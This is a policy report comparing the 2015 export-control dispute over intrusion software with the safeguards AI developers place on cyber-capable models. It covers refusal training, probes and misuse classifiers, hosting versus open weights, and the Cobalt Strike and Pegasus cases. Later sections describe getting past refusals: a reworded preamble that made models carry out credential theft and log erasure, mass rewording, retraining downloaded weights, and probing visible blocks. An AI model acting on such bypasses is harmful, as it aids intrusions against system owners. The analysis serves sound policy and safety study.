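# Safeguards in AI models against cyber misuse, and the comparison with export controls on intrusion software

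## The 2015 dispute over intrusion software

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants can read a program, find a flaw in it and write code that uses the flaw to break in. Attackers want this ability, and so do defenders, who often have to show that a flaw is dangerous before anyone will repair it. In cybersecurity, "dual use" means that the same request to a model may serve attack or defence. As a safeguard against attackers, developers train models to refuse some requests. When a model runs on their own servers, they can also monitor how customers use it, check who the customers are and cut them off.

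Governments can also use export controls, which require a company to obtain a licence before it sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In 2026 export controls were applied to an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Opponents of such controls point to 2015, when the US government proposed to license exports of hacking tools. Security researchers defeated that plan by arguing that it would hamper defenders and barely slow attackers, and opponents argue that controls on cyber-capable AI will fail for the same reasons. One reply to this 2015 comparison is that safeguards make AI a different case. Judging that reply requires knowing what the researchers objected to in 2015.

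### What the Wassenaar Arrangement covers

Most Western lists of controlled "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civil and military uses, derive from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded a Cold War embargo system in the mid-1990s. Bromley and Brockmann (2026) count 42 participating states in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, a handbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital rights group, noted that the Arrangement is not a treaty, so an entry on the list has no legal force until a member state writes it into national law. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, add that no member can veto another's exports. Russia participates, but China, Brazil and Israel do not, although Israel applies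 the dual-use list voluntarily.

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, with spyware in mind, added tools for breaking into computers to their export control list. *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), by the London campaign group Privacy International, gave the example of FinFisher, commercial spyware whose users had allegedly targeted some 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers and politicians. Britain steered the new entries through the negotiations.

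The entries rely on a definition of intrusion software. To qualify, a program must be specially designed or modified to escape monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or alter data, or change the "standard execution path" of another program so that instructions from outside will run. An exploit is code that uses a flaw (a vulnerability) to gain access to a system, and many exploits change the execution path in this way.

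The members listed the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also listed the "technology" for developing it, which in export law means technical knowledge. With FinFisher, the program that hides on the victim's laptop is intrusion software and needs no licence, but the system that installs it through a fake update needs one, as does the software that sends it commands. British officials explained this design to Privacy International. A control on intrusion software itself would have hindered researchers who send each other malware samples, and anyone who crossed a border with an infected device might have needed a licence.

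### The American proposal and the objections

European Union states applied the entries from the start of 2015, and few people outside the field noticed. The controversy began on 20 May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that handles dual-use exports, published its own draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), in the Federal Register.

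BIS proposed to require a licence for exports to every destination except Canada and to remove nearly all the standing exceptions, including the one for mass-market software. It wrote that the entries included penetration-testing products, which security firms use to attack a client's network, at the client's request, and find its weak points. It counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology. It also announced a presumption of refusal for anything with rootkit capabilities, which hide an intruder's presence on a machine, or zero-day capabilities, which exploit flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. BIS would have reviewed exports to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and the governments of a few close allies more favourably, but exporters would still have had to apply for a licence.

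Part of the trouble was the 2013 definition, which critics had attacked before BIS published anything. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, argued that it describes a technique and then treats it as a sign of bad intent. That technique, changing the execution path of a running program, is routine engineering. Their example was Detours, a Microsoft library for intercepting and redirecting what other programs do, which engineers use to monitor and debug software and to patch security holes. Under the 2013 wording, Detours counts both as intrusion software and as a tool for making it.

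Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, gave BIS further examples of defensive tools that the rule would have covered. One was the malware sandbox, a sealed environment in which analysts run a captured virus and watch what it does. Most antivirus engines contain one. Because a sandbox "communicates with" intrusion software, its makers would have needed a licence to export it. They would also have needed a licence to export programs that look for flaws by generating exploits automatically, which software makers value because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Bratus argued more generally that defenders succeed by automating their work across whole organisations or the whole internet, so a control on automation favours attackers.

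Reports of flaws raised a separate problem because they often cross borders. Mulholland (2016), a vice president at the software company VMware, told Congress on its behalf in *Testimony for the Record* that over half of the vulnerability reports it had received from outsiders in 2015 came from Wassenaar countries. According to the testimony quoted by HSToday, the sender would have needed an export licence in most cases. That claim depends on the critics' reading of the entries; officials in London and Washington denied that anyone would need a licence to report a flaw.

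Hewlett-Packard's experience is harder to dismiss because it was an actual loss, not a forecast. Its Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the makers to fix, and it sponsored a hacking contest called Pwn2Own. According to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, the company reportedly spent more than $1 million studying the changes, then withdrew from the contest's Japanese edition, blaming the difficulty of obtaining licences in real time. Threatpost reported that the obstacle was Japan's existing version of the controls, not the American draft. The organiser looked for another sponsor.

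Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the company would have to request thousands of licences, maybe tens of thousands, because its staff discuss flaws with one another across borders, in emails, code reviews, bug trackers and instant messages, and sometimes in person. They wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to get it fixed, and they wanted Google to be free to share information with its own engineers in any country.

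Universities faced a similar difficulty even within the United States. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", and many of the graduate students Bratus supervised were foreign nationals. Published research was exempt. But some of his group's work, such as that on electricity "smart grid" devices, required non-disclosure agreements with manufacturers, and the exemption did not cover these private exchanges.

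Privacy International thought much of the alarm was misplaced. BIS officials had told the group that the rule would not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits, and that an American researcher could show one at a conference in Germany without a licence. Britain had been applying the same entries since January, and it did not interpret them as requiring licences for zero-days, vulnerability reports or fuzzers, which feed malformed input to a program to find flaws. Privacy International conceded that the American wording lacked clear protection for research and that BIS had sidelined exemptions in the Wassenaar text.

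BIS then published answers to common questions, in which it took largely the same position. Malware samples, proofs of concept (small exploits that demonstrate a flaw), and information about a flaw and its causes would not need a licence. A licence would be required for knowledge of how to turn a flaw into a controllable exploit, one that reliably defeats a machine's protections.

Bratus made a good argument against that distinction. Software makers give priority to flaws that an attacker can still exploit reliably despite modern protections, and low priority to the rest. BIS had therefore controlled the information that vendors most need, while leaving uncontrolled what they value least. After a BIS official said the rule would cover tools for developing zero-days for sale, EFF made the related point that researchers use the same tools to write harmless demonstrations, which differ only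 in not being for sale.

Privacy International was probably right about what the drafters intended, but not all governments have read the controls as its account would suggest. Bromley and Brockmann report that some governments treat transfers of exploits as covered. A company that develops exploits for governments also told Bromley and Brockmann that the controls apply to its exports.

### Withdrawal, renegotiation and the rules now in force

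Wolf (2016), the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, testified that BIS's request for comments on the draft drew more than 260, "virtually all of them negative"; the law firm Wiggin and Dana quoted his testimony in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. Over a hundred members of Congress wrote to the national security adviser to ask her to intervene. Ruohonen and Kimppa date the withdrawal of the draft to July 2015, the month the comment period closed. The news that the administration would reopen the Wassenaar text itself came on 29 February 2016. In *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, a speech on the House floor that day, Langevin (2016) thanked President Obama and called the controls potentially "hugely detrimental to our national security".

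US negotiators tried and failed to have the concept of intrusion software removed from the list. They did win three changes, which the Arrangement published in December 2017 and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes in *Information Security Controls* (2021).

The first change replaced "operation" of and "communication with" intrusion software, the wording in the 2013 entries, with "command and control". This probably exempts malware sandboxes, which exchange signals with a captured virus but do not direct an intrusion. Tools that generate intrusion software stayed on the list.

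The second change was a note exempting technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with those dealing with it. The note applies only to the entries on technology, so it does not exempt exports of testing products. The third change exempts software that only delivers updates with the owner's permission.

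BIS wrote the amended text into US law in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original amendment. It imposed a licence requirement and in the same document lifted most of it, through a new exception named Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. An exporter who wants to use ACE has to work through several conditions:

- **Destination.** ACE is unavailable for a short list of countries under the tightest US restrictions.
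- **Recipient.** Government bodies in a longer list of countries of concern need a licence, with narrow carve-outs. So do private recipients in the more sensitive of those countries, unless they are banks, insurers, medical institutions or subsidiaries of US companies, or the export serves vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
- **Purpose.** ACE does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

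Unlike the control that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2015, this one depends mostly on who receives an item and for what purpose, although the technical definition still decides which items are in scope. BIS expected only 170 additional licence applications a year, with paperwork costing $2,520 in total, but Google alone had forecast thousands of applications under the earlier draft. This comparison makes the new rule look somewhat less burdensome than it is. BIS had no trade data for the new entries, so it extrapolated from telecommunications and computing exports in general. Its cost figure also covers only filling in forms, at about half an hour each, whereas Hewlett-Packard's million dollars went on research into what the rules required. Still, the protest did not recur, and BIS received only twelve comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. Its *Information Security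 Controls* (2022) postponed the start date to 7 March 2022.

The controls were still in force in March 2026, when Bromley and Brockmann published their guide, and governments have shown new interest in them since 2024. Twenty-seven states, including the United States, have endorsed a voluntary code under the Pall Mall Process, a Franco-British initiative against the spread of commercial hacking tools. The code commits them to using export controls on such tools. But Britain's notice of August 2015 remains the only national guidance devoted to the intrusion software entries, and companies still complain that they cannot tell how the rules apply when a tester writes an exploit to probe a client's defences and nothing is then reported to the software's maker.

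In 2021 the European Union added a catch-all provision for unlisted surveillance items, but Bromley and Brockmann found no report of any member state using it. The law firm Wikborg Rein counts ten member states that have gone further and require authorisation for such items under national rules.

When customers use software over the internet without downloading it, states also disagree about whether this access is an export, who the exporter is, and which step in the transaction requires a licence. This was a side issue in 2015, but it matters more for AI because companies supply many of the most capable models this way.

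### The 2015 comparison, premise by premise

Applied to AI, the argument from 2015 has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A control defined by technical features catches defensive and offensive work alike.
2. A tool works the same for every holder, so the transfer is the only point of control.
3. Attackers can get equivalents elsewhere.

Therefore transfer controls burden defenders more than attackers.

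The objectors of 2015 focused mainly on premise 1, and Detours and the malware sandbox are good evidence for it. But the premise needs qualifying, because the expected burden on defenders fell a long way after negotiators exempted particular purposes and BIS added tests of recipient and use, even though the definition of intrusion software stayed the same.

Premise 2 needed little defence at the time, because intrusion tools were mostly shipped tools, meaning the maker hands over a working copy that runs on the holder's own machines. A vendor can add licence checks to that copy, but criminals circulate cracked versions of commercial tools without them. ACE has the same limit. Its test of purpose depends on what the exporter knows or has reason to know at the time of export, and a buyer's plans may change a month later.

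Support for premise 3 is more mixed. Export controls do not apply to published software, and Bratus listed free frameworks, including Metasploit, that already automated much of the work of an intrusion. Several important countries are also outside the Arrangement. But Privacy International argued that export controls had stopped surveillance companies from selling spying tools to some of the most repressive regimes. Both claims can be true, because a security ministry that wants a finished spyware product backed by a vendor has fewer places to look than a criminal who wants an exploit.

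Safeguards bear mainly on premise 2, and explaining why requires a few terms. An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) can run the model and change it. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and after that the model is much like a shipped tool.

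Some safeguards, such as a learned tendency to refuse, are part of the model's weights and go wherever the weights go. Service-side safeguards, such as request screening, account monitoring and identity checks, run on the provider's servers around the model. If they work, premise 2 is false for hosted models, because the provider makes a new decision at every request, can treat two customers differently, and can withdraw access from a customer who turns out to be an attacker. The seller of a penetration-testing product in 2015 could do none of this after delivering a copy.

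Safeguards may also weaken premise 1. A provider that knows who is asking and what the same account has requested before need not judge requests by technical features alone, much as BIS stopped relying on the definition alone in 2021. It is less clear how much this helps, because a defender and an attacker may send identical requests, and an attacker can lie about the purpose. No provider's safeguards can change premise 3. If an open-weight model can do the same work, an attacker refused by one company can download that model instead.

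## What control a maker keeps after a tool is delivered

"Control" of a tool covers several abilities, five of which matter here, and a maker can have some of them without the others. The 2015 argument's assumption that a maker loses control once a customer has the tool is therefore too vague to test. A "use" means one occasion when somebody puts the tool to work, such as infecting one phone, probing one network or sending one request to a model.

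1. Seeing a use: the maker can find out that it is happening, and what it consists of, without the user's help.
2. Telling one use from another: the maker, or a mechanism the maker built, can sort acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.
3. Refusing a single use: the maker can block it and leave the same customer free to carry on with others.
4. Cutting off a single user: the maker can end all further use by one customer without disturbing the rest.
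5. Changing the rules later: the maker can impose new limits on customers who already have the tool.

Most of the difficulty is in telling uses apart. They are fairly easy to distinguish by the customer's identity or the target's country, but much harder to distinguish by purpose, because the only difference between a tester's command and a criminal's may be whether the network's owner agreed to it.

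| Tool | See a use | Tell uses apart | Refuse one use | Cut off one user | Change the rules later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded exploit kit | No | No | No | No | No |
| Licensed penetration-testing software | Very little | No | No | Can stop renewals and updates; cracked copies keep working | Only in new versions |
| Exploit kit rented on its operator's servers | Yes | By technical details such as the victim's country or browser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
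| Government spyware (Pegasus) | Disputed | By the target's phone number | Yes, for blocked numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted model | Yes | By the content of the request, with errors | Yes | Yes, though the user may return under another name | Yes |
| Open-weight model | No | Only as far as training built it into the weights | Only until the holder removes the safeguard | No | Only in new releases |

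Some of the intrusion tools in the first four rows left their makers with some control after delivery, unlike the one in the first row. The difference depends mostly on where the software runs.

### Exploit kits and Cobalt Strike

An exploit kit is a bundle of exploits installed on a web server. When a victim's browser loads a page from that server, the kit detects which software the browser is running and tries a matching exploit. A criminal who downloads a kit installs it on a server they choose, and its author may never learn what happens to it.

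Customers of Blackhole, a leading exploit kit of the early 2010s, could license a copy for their own server or rent time on a server that its developers ran. Each attack made with the rented version went through the developers' server, so they could count the victims, turn away visitors from particular countries and close a customer's account. Criminals who rent out kits have their own reasons to want these powers, such as getting paid and staying out of trouble with the local police, but hosting the kit gives an operator the same powers whatever the motive, without any change to the exploits.

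Cobalt Strike is a commercial program, first developed in 2012, that security testers use to imitate an intruder. Once its Beacon component is on a machine, the tester has remote access. Fortra, which has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, checks buyers before it sells them a licence and ships them a copy. Like an export licence check, this happens before delivery and does not cover people who never apply.

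Criminals got the program anyway, by stealing older versions and disabling the licence protection. Britain's National Crime Agency dates the trade in pirated copies to the mid-2010s and links them to investigations into Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti, which were behind many ransomware attacks. The legal version's training guides and videos made it easy for unskilled criminals to learn to use the program. In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service, which has over 100,000 people. According to Microsoft, they took over more than 80% of its IT system and forced the organisation offline. Microsoft also counted attempts to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with cracked copies over two years.

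Fortra could not turn these copies off remotely, but it could look for the servers they relied on. A criminal who uses Cobalt Strike has to run a server that the infected machines can reach, and investigators can scan the internet for such servers. Fortra began doing this in 2023 with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share information about threats. They asked US courts for permission to seize domains and sent notices to hosting companies.

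Police forces joined the effort with a week of action in June 2024. Officers and their partners flagged 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them, or 86%, were offline by the end of the week. The National Crime Agency said this was the result of more than two and a half years of work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains, and that the average time they took to remove an unauthorised server after detecting it had fallen to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. By March 2025, the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen 80% in two years, according to Fortra's figures in The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

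This is a better result than one would expect from the 2015 argument. With help from courts and police, a determined vendor regained some control over copies it had lost years before. But the 80% figure is Fortra's own and covers only servers that Fortra and its partners could find. It leaves out criminals who hid their servers better or switched to another tool. Taking down a server also leaves the cracked program on the criminal's disk, so the criminal can run it on another server.

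In terms of the five powers, Fortra gained a slow and indirect way to cut off users, which depended on hosting companies complying with its requests. It never gained a way to distinguish uses by purpose. The scans separated unlicensed copies from licensed ones, which is a good way to identify criminals but would not expose a paying customer who broke into someone else's network.

### Spyware with a kill switch

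The claim that makers have no control over intrusion tools after delivery is harder to defend for government spyware. The best-documented example is Pegasus, which infects phones and extracts their data. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus and licenses it to intelligence and police agencies.

For years NSO Group said it had no view of what its customers did. In its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021), the company wrote that it did not operate Pegasus, could not monitor its immediate use, and had not yet determined whether any technical solution could stop customers from targeting vulnerable groups. Yet in the same report NSO put allegations of misuse at less than 0.5% of the instances in which customers had used Pegasus over three years. To calculate that share, NSO needed at least an estimate of how often customers used it.

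Two years later the company described a good deal more control. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) lists these features:

- Settings for each customer, which limit what the system will do under that customer's contract and export licence. They sit in a part of the system that only NSO can change.
- A check of each target's device identifier against a blocklist. If it finds a match, Pegasus uninstalls itself.
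- An "operator statement", in which the person ordering an infection gives the legal ground and names the authority that approved it. NSO was still working out which types of customer would have to fill it in.
- An audit log of each operator's activity, including the targets, which the customer cannot alter. NSO can inspect it only during an investigation and with the customer's permission.
- A kill switch, with which NSO can shut down a customer's whole system remotely and disconnect it from every infected phone. The customer cannot restart it.

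On this account, NSO can cut off a single user and change the rules after delivery. It can also block individual uses, but only based on who the target is. An earlier episode, reported in The Times of Israel's *Israel's NSO Group has disabled its spyware from hacking UK phones*, supports this. The article relays claims by unnamed sources quoted in the Guardian. They said NSO learned that someone had apparently used Pegasus against the former wife of Dubai's ruler and her lawyers in Britain, then sent out an update in the middle of the night that stopped all customers from targeting British numbers. They said American, Canadian, Australian, New Zealand and Israeli numbers were also off limits.

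NSO has used the kill switch, or something like it, several times. TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (January 2026) collected the company's figures: five customers disconnected between 2016 and 2021, at a cost of more than $100 million in revenue; six suspended or terminated in the report covering 2022 and 2023, at a cost of $57 million; and one dropped in 2024. TechCrunch's *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* reports that the number given during a 2025 trial was ten. These totals don't quite agree, perhaps because some suspensions were temporary, and nobody outside the company can check them because NSO does not name its customers. Still, NSO has said in court as well as in its publicity that it cut customers off, and a vendor that wants to appear to have no control over its customers has little reason to invent that.

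The dispute is over whether the maker can see how its tool is used. The trial came out of a lawsuit by WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, over the use of Pegasus against 1,400 of its users. NSO had long said that its customers ran the system, not the company. *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*, in The Record, reports that WhatsApp's lawyers concluded the opposite after taking sworn statements from NSO executives. The lawyers wrote that "NSO's customers' role is minimal", because a customer entered a phone number and pressed "Install", and the system did the rest. One NSO vice president testified that the company had obtained the WhatsApp accounts that delivered the spyware, and had set up and controlled the servers that planted it and carried the stolen data back to the customer.

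NSO's spokesman repeated that only clients operate the system and that the company has no access to the intelligence it gathers. Both accounts may be partly right. An agency could choose every target while NSO's machines carried out every attack, and those machines could pass on the stolen data without any employee reading it. The route the attack took matters more to the question of control than the vendor's promise not to look, because if each infection ran through servers NSO controlled, NSO could have built a way to see it.

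In December 2024 the court found against NSO because the company had itself exceeded its authorised access by sending its code through WhatsApp's servers and learning about the target devices that way, according to EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers*. So the judge treated the attack as the vendor's own act. In October 2025 she barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The finding is not final, because NSO appealed. The parties were still filing briefs in May 2026, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, submitted its own.

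Some intrusion tools did offer control after delivery, but the evidence indicates that neither NSO nor Fortra had software that judged each use by its purpose. The closest thing is the operator statement, in which the operator gives the purpose. As NSO describes it, the system records the answer but does not assess whether it is true, so an official who wants to spy on a journalist can write "terrorism".

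NSO's record gives another reason for caution about relying on hosting to keep AI safe. The company had strong powers but mostly acted after outsiders had reported concerns. By its own account, the vast majority of recent allegations came from the press, campaign groups and similar sources. It received 39 such reports from January 2021 to the end of 2023 and opened 19 investigations. NSO also had reasons not to look for misuse. Its customers were states that insisted on secrecy, its legal defence depended on its distance from their operations, and the six customers it dropped had been worth an average of about $9.5 million each. An AI company loses almost nothing when it closes one ordinary account, which ought to make it readier to act, but a large corporate or government contract might put it in much the same position as NSO.

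### Trained-in and service-side safeguards

A provider of AI models can also run its product on its own servers and shape the product's behaviour during training. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey by an AI policy research group of what leading developers do, sorts current practice into five kinds at three levels. Filtering the training data and further training afterwards apply to the model, while monitoring and access control apply to its deployment. The fifth kind, testing before release, helps a company decide what to release and on what terms, but does not itself prevent misuse.

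For the comparison with 2015, it is more useful to divide AI safeguards into trained-in safeguards, which are part of the model's weights and are delivered with them, and service-side safeguards, which stay on the provider's servers. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly separates measures that limit what a model can do by altering its weights or training from those that detect misuse and intervene, or control who gets access.

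The main safeguard trained into AI models against cyber misuse is a tendency to refuse. It gives the maker two of the five powers in a limited form: telling one use from another, and refusing a single use. The maker exercises both in advance, through training. The weights don't send requests back to the maker, so the maker can't see them. The maker also can't cut anyone off or update the safeguard in copies that other people hold, and those people can retrain the model to stop refusing.

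Filtering a subject out of the training data makes a model worse at that subject for everybody, whatever their purpose. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper of August 2026, describes filtering as the most laborious way to shape a model but also the one with the most fundamental effect, on the grounds that a model cannot produce information that was missing from its training unless somebody adds it through later training or in the request. That makes filtering attractive for open-weight models, but a model that has never read about exploits is of little help to a defender who needs to understand one. A related method, unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge after training, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists its resistance to hostile retraining as an open question.

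The other three powers come from the service side. Logs and monitors let the provider see what people ask for. Access control lets it decide who may ask, and account closure lets it cut a person off. The provider can also change the rules later. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's guide for policymakers, describes how a provider can flag, warn, restrict or ban a user and then use what it learned from monitoring to improve its safeguards. The service side can also duplicate the two powers that training provides. A misuse classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers, can tell uses apart and block one of them even when the main model would have complied.

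Hosting a model also strengthens its trained-in safeguards. When a provider finds that a certain wording gets past its model's refusals, it can retrain the model and replace the weights on its servers, and every customer then gets the new version. Users also cannot retrain the weights except through the provider. The two kinds of safeguard are therefore less independent than the division suggests.

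The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, also covers tools that look for traces of AI use in the wider world after deployment. Like Fortra's scans for cracked servers, these tools work outside the product and usually after the event. How often a safeguard works can't be inferred from the powers it is meant to give a provider. According to the survey, there is little evidence on how well safeguards perform across diverse real-world uses, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

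### The same weights in two places

To separate the effect of hosting from that of the model itself, suppose a provider trains a model to refuse requests for working exploits and runs it on its own servers behind a monitor. A stranger then gets a copy of the weights, by theft or because the provider published them, and stores it on a home computer. The weights are identical, so if someone asks both copies to write an exploit for an unpatched mail server, with the same settings, each will refuse in much the same words. At this point, the trained-in safeguard is equally strong in both copies.

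When a provider hosts a model, a monitor can detect that one account has submitted fifty rewordings of the same request, and the provider can close the account. An attacker running a downloaded copy can use a script to try ten thousand rewordings overnight without anyone knowing. If one works, it will keep working on that copy indefinitely, whereas the provider can fix the hosted model as soon as it learns of the trick. The attacker can also retrain the downloaded copy instead of rewording the request. The model is the same in both cases, so the provider's additional control in the first case comes from hosting.

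A company can have most of the control that a hosted AI model gives its provider without using any machine learning. For example, it could put an ordinary exploit framework such as Metasploit behind a website and have customers send commands through their browsers. The company would see every command, and could ban a customer or change the rules overnight. It could also refuse any command aimed at an internet address that the customer has not proved they own, which is a crude but useful test of whether the owner agreed.

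The company can't judge a request by its content, because a command to Metasploit, or a phone number typed into Pegasus, contains almost no information about why somebody wants the thing done. By contrast, people write to an AI model in ordinary language. They paste in code, explain what they are working on and ask further questions, and all of this is evidence about their purpose, even if some of it is false. A model can read that evidence in every request, which no compliance department could do by hand.

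The reply to the 2015 comparison is therefore mainly about hosted software, and only secondarily about AI. It applies partly to Pegasus, whose vendor had most of the same powers, but not to an open-weight model, which is close to a downloaded exploit kit except that its maker has left some instructions in it. Makers of other products could also add the ability to judge requests. A spyware vendor, for example, could have a language model read its operator statements and reject those in which the stated crime does not fit the target.

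An AI provider can know less about the target than NSO, whose system always has the target's phone number. If someone asks a model for an exploit against a type of mail server and runs it elsewhere, the provider has to infer their purpose without knowing whose server they mean to attack. The provider can see more when the model works as an agent and carries out the intrusion itself, because the target's address and whatever the target's machines send back pass through the provider's servers.

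## Refusal training and misuse classifiers

A provider that has to infer a user's purpose from text can act on the inference by training the model to refuse or by using a separate misuse classifier to screen and block conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI do both, and each method starts from a written policy on which requests the company wants its models to answer.

### How a model learns to refuse

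In the first phase of training a language model learns to predict text, and at that point it will continue an exploit as readily as a recipe. Refusal comes from later training, which runs roughly like this:

1. The developer writes the policy, a detailed document such as a model specification or "constitution". Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe this as the usual starting point.
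2. People and other AI models write sample requests and pair each one with the answer the policy calls for. The set needs harmless requests that look like harmful ones, or the model will learn to refuse the whole subject.
3. The developer trains the model on these pairs. Each pair shifts the weights a little, so that the approved kind of answer becomes more probable for requests of that kind.
4. In a further phase, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's recent models also learn to reason at length before they answer, which the company says helps them follow its policies.
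5. The developer attacks the model and trains it on the attacks that work. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one named GPT-Red, to write prompts designed to get past refusals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in its fixed tests come from an attacker that played no part in training, to check that the resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks.

Refusal training gives a model a tendency to refuse requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse, not a rule that anyone could look up, and the resemblance can be superficial. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the AI security firm Irregular, gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their preamble. Both asked the model to use a set of cloud credentials to find files with words like "password" in their names, download them, and erase the logs. All three models refused one version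 and carried out the other.

A model trained to refuse can take earlier messages into account. When Anthropic's reviewers had a simulated user ask for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, Claude Mythos 5 refused the later requests because of what the user had already assembled through the earlier ones.

### How a classifier screens a conversation

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have identical weights, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers, so any difference between them in cybersecurity comes from how Anthropic serves them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes how the screening works.

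As the model processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A small classifier called a probe checks these numbers in every conversation. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. This takes very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

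Flagged conversations go to a second classifier, a separate language model that takes much more compute to run. Its output and the probe's together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Both the user's requests and the model's responses are screened, so a conversation that begins harmlessly can still be blocked once it starts to produce an exploit.

The next step depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, the request automatically goes to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user gets a notice. Developers who use Fable 5 through its programming interface receive a refusal with a reason and can choose to have such requests go to the weaker model instead.

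To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, altered them to imitate the jailbreaks that worried it most, and then added automated attacks on the current version. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, reasoning that these make widespread abuse possible.

The finished system's behavior reflects that emphasis. On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build exploits for 41 recent flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the stronger model had often done a fair amount of work before it was blocked. Flagging seems to depend on a pattern building up, and 10a Labs, an outside tester, reported the same after spending about 20 hours trying to get the system to write ransomware.

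How much capability a user loses by falling back to Opus 4.8 depends on the task. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 reproduced known flaws in open-source software from a description in 83.8% of cases, and Opus 4.8 did so in 78.1%. Mythos 5 turned crashes in a version of the Firefox browser into working exploits in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The fallback therefore makes little difference to a defender who wants to confirm a reported bug, but it greatly limits an attacker who wants a working exploit. As Bratus pointed out in 2015, some defenders also need working exploits, so the fallback limits them as much as it limits attackers.

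Telling users that a request was blocked can help an attacker, who can vary the wording and watch what gets through. Anthropic at first hid a different Fable 5 safeguard from users, one against using the model for frontier AI development. It explained that visible safeguards have to withstand probing, which takes time to get right. It reversed the decision within days and called it "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

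### The four categories and the safety margin

In a detailed explanation of the cyber classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

| Category | Two examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; penetration testing | Block until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
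| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow in general, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, and treat any block as an error |

Even the prohibited category has legitimate uses. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software and smuggling data out of a network, and says it prohibits both because they can do a lot of harm and are common in real attacks. For high-risk dual use, the text of a request does not show who is doing the work or under what authorisation, which Anthropic says is what separates legitimate cases from harmful ones.

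Fable 5's classifiers cover activities that overlap closely with what BIS proposed to control in 2015. They block penetration testing, exploit development and rootkits, and also target the discovery of the hardest new flaws.

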